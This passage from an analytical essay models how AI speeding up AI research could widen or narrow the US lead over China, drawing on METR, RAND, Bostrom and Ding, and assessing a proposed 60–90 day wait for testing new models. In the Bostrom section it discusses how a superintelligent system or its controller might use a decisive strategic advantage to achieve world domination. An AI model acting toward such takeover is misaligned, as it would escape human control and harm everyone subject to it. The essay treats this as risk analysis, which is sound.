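If r is smaller than k, the gap settles at a / (k − r). If r is larger than k, the gap grows without limit at an increasing rate. The table starts from a gap of 5 points, with a and k as before.

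| r | Settled gap | Gap after one year | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.08 | 25 | 9 | 13 |
| 0.10 | None | 11 | 17 |
| 0.12 | None | 13 | 23 |
| 0.20 | None | 28 | 105 |

If r is 0.08, the gap eventually stops growing, and if r is 0.12, it never does, but after a year the gaps in the two cases differ by only 4 points. A single model's score is uncertain by several points, so it would take a year or two of tracking the gap to tell whether r was above or below the threshold.

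The equation assumes one leader and one follower, but several American companies alternate in the lead. It also assumes that copying is gradual, although a theft of model weights would close most of the gap overnight. It holds r constant, but r could fall as good ideas become harder to find, or rise as AI takes over more of the research.

### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence on r comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses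 that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

The estimate is fragile, since other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Outsiders can't check the rest of the case and have to trust METR's judgement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable motive for a company protecting a lead.

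These figures allow a rough estimate of r. If Anthropic's earlier pace was close to 14 points a year, AI now adds 0.9 × 0.8 × 14, which is about 10 points a year, or 0.84 a month. Anthropic's models gained about 27 points over the year in which that help built up. Dividing 0.84 by 27 gives an r of about 0.03, well below the illustrative k of 0.1. But if most of the help arrived in the last few months, while the models gained only 8 points, r would be about 0.1 and the gap would be at the threshold.

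Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the help to researchers must be much larger than a doubling. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

- Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
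- Better algorithms need both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the work done, so researchers must work 4 to 9 times as fast.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which pushes the figure to perhaps 10.

Anthropic's staff say that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which agrees surprisingly well. But self-reports are a weak check. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written earlier in 2026, Todd doubted similar claims from Anthropic's researchers because a METR study had found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

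The square root also matters for the lead. If a tenfold gain in researchers' speed only doubles progress, then a shortage of chips for experiments is limiting research. A Chinese laboratory with equally helpful models but fewer chips would therefore gain less from its models.

Other evidence points to a smaller effect. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the paper's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. METR likewise found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. However, Owen and Bye tested the models against only one paper, and researchers can work much faster with models that can't yet produce the main idea.

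Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. According to the news site Decrypt, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in late November Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a significant factor in the laboratory's better competitive position.

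The two statements may be compatible, since AI could help a great deal with a new model before the effect shows up in a yearly trend. But the October report deserves more weight because it rests on a measured index, while Kavukcuoglu made the later remark in an interview about how well the company was doing. Experts also disagree about the general question. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes one camp that expects full automation and rapid acceleration and another that sees AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

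If Anthropic has doubled its pace, the lead over China should have grown, but the gap between public models roughly halved between May and mid-August 2026. Unreleased models may explain part of this mismatch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Mythos, with no lasting change in pace, and that including internal models strengthens the case for acceleration. Chinese developers may also have sped up, with AI's help or by copying more.

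### RAND's conditions for a lasting advantage

Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, built a larger model of the same kind for *Decisive Economic Advantage*. It follows a leading and a following group of countries after AI becomes able to do all human work. Besides the gap in technology, x, it tracks the gap in deployment, z, which is how widely each side uses AI in its economy. Once the initial head start has faded, and while hardware is plentiful, the two gaps change each year by

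change in x = λx × x + β × z

change in z = ρ × x + λz × z

λx corresponds to r − k. It is negative if copying closes the technology gap and positive if better AI speeds up research enough to widen it. λz does the same for deployment. β is how much wider use improves the technology, for example by generating data, and ρ is how much better technology increases use.

The gaps can grow without limit in three ways. The first is a positive λx, the self-reinforcing research described above. The second is a "flywheel", which requires β × ρ to be larger than λx × λz. If each gap would close by 20 per cent a year on its own, λx × λz is 0.04. With β and ρ both at 0.3, β × ρ is 0.09 and the gaps grow. With both at 0.1, it is 0.01 and they close. The third applies when hardware is scarce. The leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, which allow wider use, and that use improves its technology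 and raises its income again.

Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with input values drawn at random from wide ranges. In 39 to 62 per cent of runs, depending on the assumptions, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Research was self-reinforcing in 96 per cent of those runs, and nearly all the rest came from reinvestment in hardware.

In this model, a longer head start makes the leader's dominance more extreme but barely affects whether it happens. When investment responded quickly, extending the head start from 3 months to 24 raised the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 per cent, while the share in which the gap eventually closed stayed at about 20 per cent.

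These shares can't be read as probabilities, and Sytsma does not present them as a forecast. λx was drawn evenly from −0.30 to +0.50, so five eighths of the runs began with a positive value, which means that research reinforces itself and the gap always grows. The fastest copying in the model, at −0.30, halves a gap in 2.3 years, whereas the American lead over China in benchmark scores halved about every five months in 2023 and 2024. The comparison is loose, because RAND's gap covers technology across a whole economy, which spreads more slowly than skill at benchmarks. Even so, the model's range excludes copying as fast as AI developers have achieved.

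The upper limit of 0.50 is also doubtful. Sytsma derived it from estimates of how much faster software would improve if only the leader had automated its research. Those estimates measure extra progress per year, like a in the simple equation. A constant a widens the settled gap but doesn't make it grow forever. Sytsma instead uses the figure in the term λx, which makes the extra progress increase with the gap. He adds in a footnote that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, runaway growth would turn into a very large but finite gap.

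Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. Strong measures against the leader's research and hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the runs without self-reinforcing research, but in only 12 per cent of those with it. Earlier action worked better in both groups.

### A decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough for a project "to achieve complete world domination". Whether a project gains one depends on how its lead compares with the length of the *takeoff*, the time AI needs to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, a project that is a few months ahead can complete its takeoff before its closest rival begins. If it lasts decades, rivals have time to copy. Between those extremes, Bostrom thought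 either outcome was possible. The past technology races he collected had gaps of a few months to a few years, so he did not need to assume an unusually long lead.

As *Decisive Economic Advantage* notes, Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that gradual, continuous progress could still produce a decisive advantage. Arithmetic supports this, because a lead that stays constant in months becomes a larger gap in capability as progress speeds up. A six-month lead is worth 7 points when capability grows by 14 points a year and 70 points when it grows by 140. Cotra writes that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. A lead of three to nine months would then be a large part of the takeoff.

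One reply is that leaders do not always use such an advantage. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not take over the world. Bostrom discussed this case and answered that governments have scruples, internal disputes and doubts about whether a plan would work, and that a superintelligent system might have fewer of them. The argument therefore depends on an AI system, or someone in firm control of one, being willing to act. A company that answers to a government, customers and staff faces more of the obstacles that held back the United States.

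Another reply is that a project gives up the sales that would pay for its chips if it keeps its best model private to protect its lead. This objection is weaker if the private model quickly produces something valuable enough to cover the project's costs.

### Ding's case for spreading a technology widely

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that being first matters less than most governments think. In his view, a general-purpose technology such as electricity or computing raises national power mainly by making the whole economy more productive. That takes decades and benefits the country that spreads the technology most widely, even if another country invented it. Success usually depends on how many ordinary engineers a country trains to adapt the technology to different industries.

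Ding's examples are the three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries. But the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy, partly because machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through American manufacturing, helped by a large supply of mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics and important kinds of memory chips, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economic power. Computers spread further through the American economy than through Japan's, and Japan never overtook the United States.

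If Ding is right, a lead of a few months in models is worth little by itself. Mansfield found that large firms generally took more than ten years to adopt an important new technique, so a country whose best models are seven months behind could easily be years ahead in using AI. Sytsma's post on *Decisive Economic Advantage* similarly suggests that China might gain an advantage without the best models because it can deploy and build on a large scale.

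There are good reasons to doubt that the pattern will hold unchanged for AI. It rests on only three cases, and in each of them people had to learn to use the new machines. AI that can do an engineer's work may reduce the need for engineers to spread it. Some uses also don't depend on wide adoption. Bletchley Park didn't need British industry to adopt computing in order to read German messages, and a state that could break its rivals' encryption would need only one agency with the right model. Ding's argument is therefore stronger for economic power over decades than for an intelligence or military advantage over months.

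### Forecasts of the American lead

Estimates of the American lead range from three months, which Raschka measured in December 2026, to nine months, which Ahmed thinks is possible. They differ partly because people measure the lead in different ways.

Chhabra said the lead could have been twice as long without distillation. In the simple equation, with a unchanged, this would mean distillation provides half of all copying. Likewise, a lead of 4.3 months would grow to almost nine if tighter rules halved k. Halving all copying would be difficult, though, because Chinese companies could still draw on published research, open models and returning staff.

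Chip controls instead lower f. Epoch AI expects the gap in computing power to narrow only slightly over the next two or three years, which suggests that f will not change much either. A lead of three to nine months therefore looks like a reasonable forecast for the next year or two, as long as r stays below k.

That condition may not hold for long. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and could come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Extrapolating like this is risky, but recent forecasts have underestimated progress. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI progress, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models Anthropic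 had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Can a leader afford to wait 60 to 90 days?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law for the most advanced AI developers. One part would make them wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Testers could use that time to check the stronger model for dangerous behaviour.

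How much time the developer loses depends mainly on what it can still do during the wait. If it could do nothing, a 90-day wait would set it back 90 days. But Amodei's rule would delay only one use of the new model, so researchers could keep working with older ones.

By METR's figures, Anthropic's pace is about 1.9 times the old one, and AI accounts for about 0.72 of that 1.9, or 38 per cent. Losing all AI help for 90 days would therefore set such a developer back by about 34 days. A developer that kept its older models would lose less. For example, if a new model would have raised its pace by a quarter, it would lose 18 days by waiting 90 days for that model.

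The table shows the lead that would remain after one 90-day wait if the rival kept its normal pace throughout.

| What the leader loses during the wait | Progress lost | Lead left from 3 months | Lead left from 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research | 90 days | 0 | 6.0 months |
| All help from AI | 34 days | 1.9 months | 7.9 months |
| Only the new model's help | 18 days | 2.4 months | 8.4 months |

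A leader nine months ahead can wait as long as any row requires without losing its lead. A leader three months ahead can do so under the rule as Amodei describes it, but not if the rule stopped research altogether.

The rule would apply again to each much stronger model, so the delays would add up. If such a model arrives every six months and each wait sets the leader back 34 days, the leader's pace falls from 14 points a year to about 11.4. In the simple equation, the settled lead then shrinks from 4.3 months to 3.0. It does not disappear, because the leader is still faster than the follower would be on its own. If each wait stopped all research for 90 days, the leader would gain only 7 points a year, less than the 8 that the follower gains from its own work, and the follower would catch up.

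How long the damage lasts depends on r and k. If r is 0.03 and k is 0.1, less than half of the ground lost in one wait is still missing a year later. If r is 0.12, the loss grows by about a quarter over the year. So the wait does the most damage when AI is speeding up research most, which is also when an undetected fault in one model could do the most harm to the next. A company or government worried about both the lost ground and the faults would have good reason to test the rule early, while AI contributes less than half of the pace of research and a mistake in setting the length of the wait does little damage.
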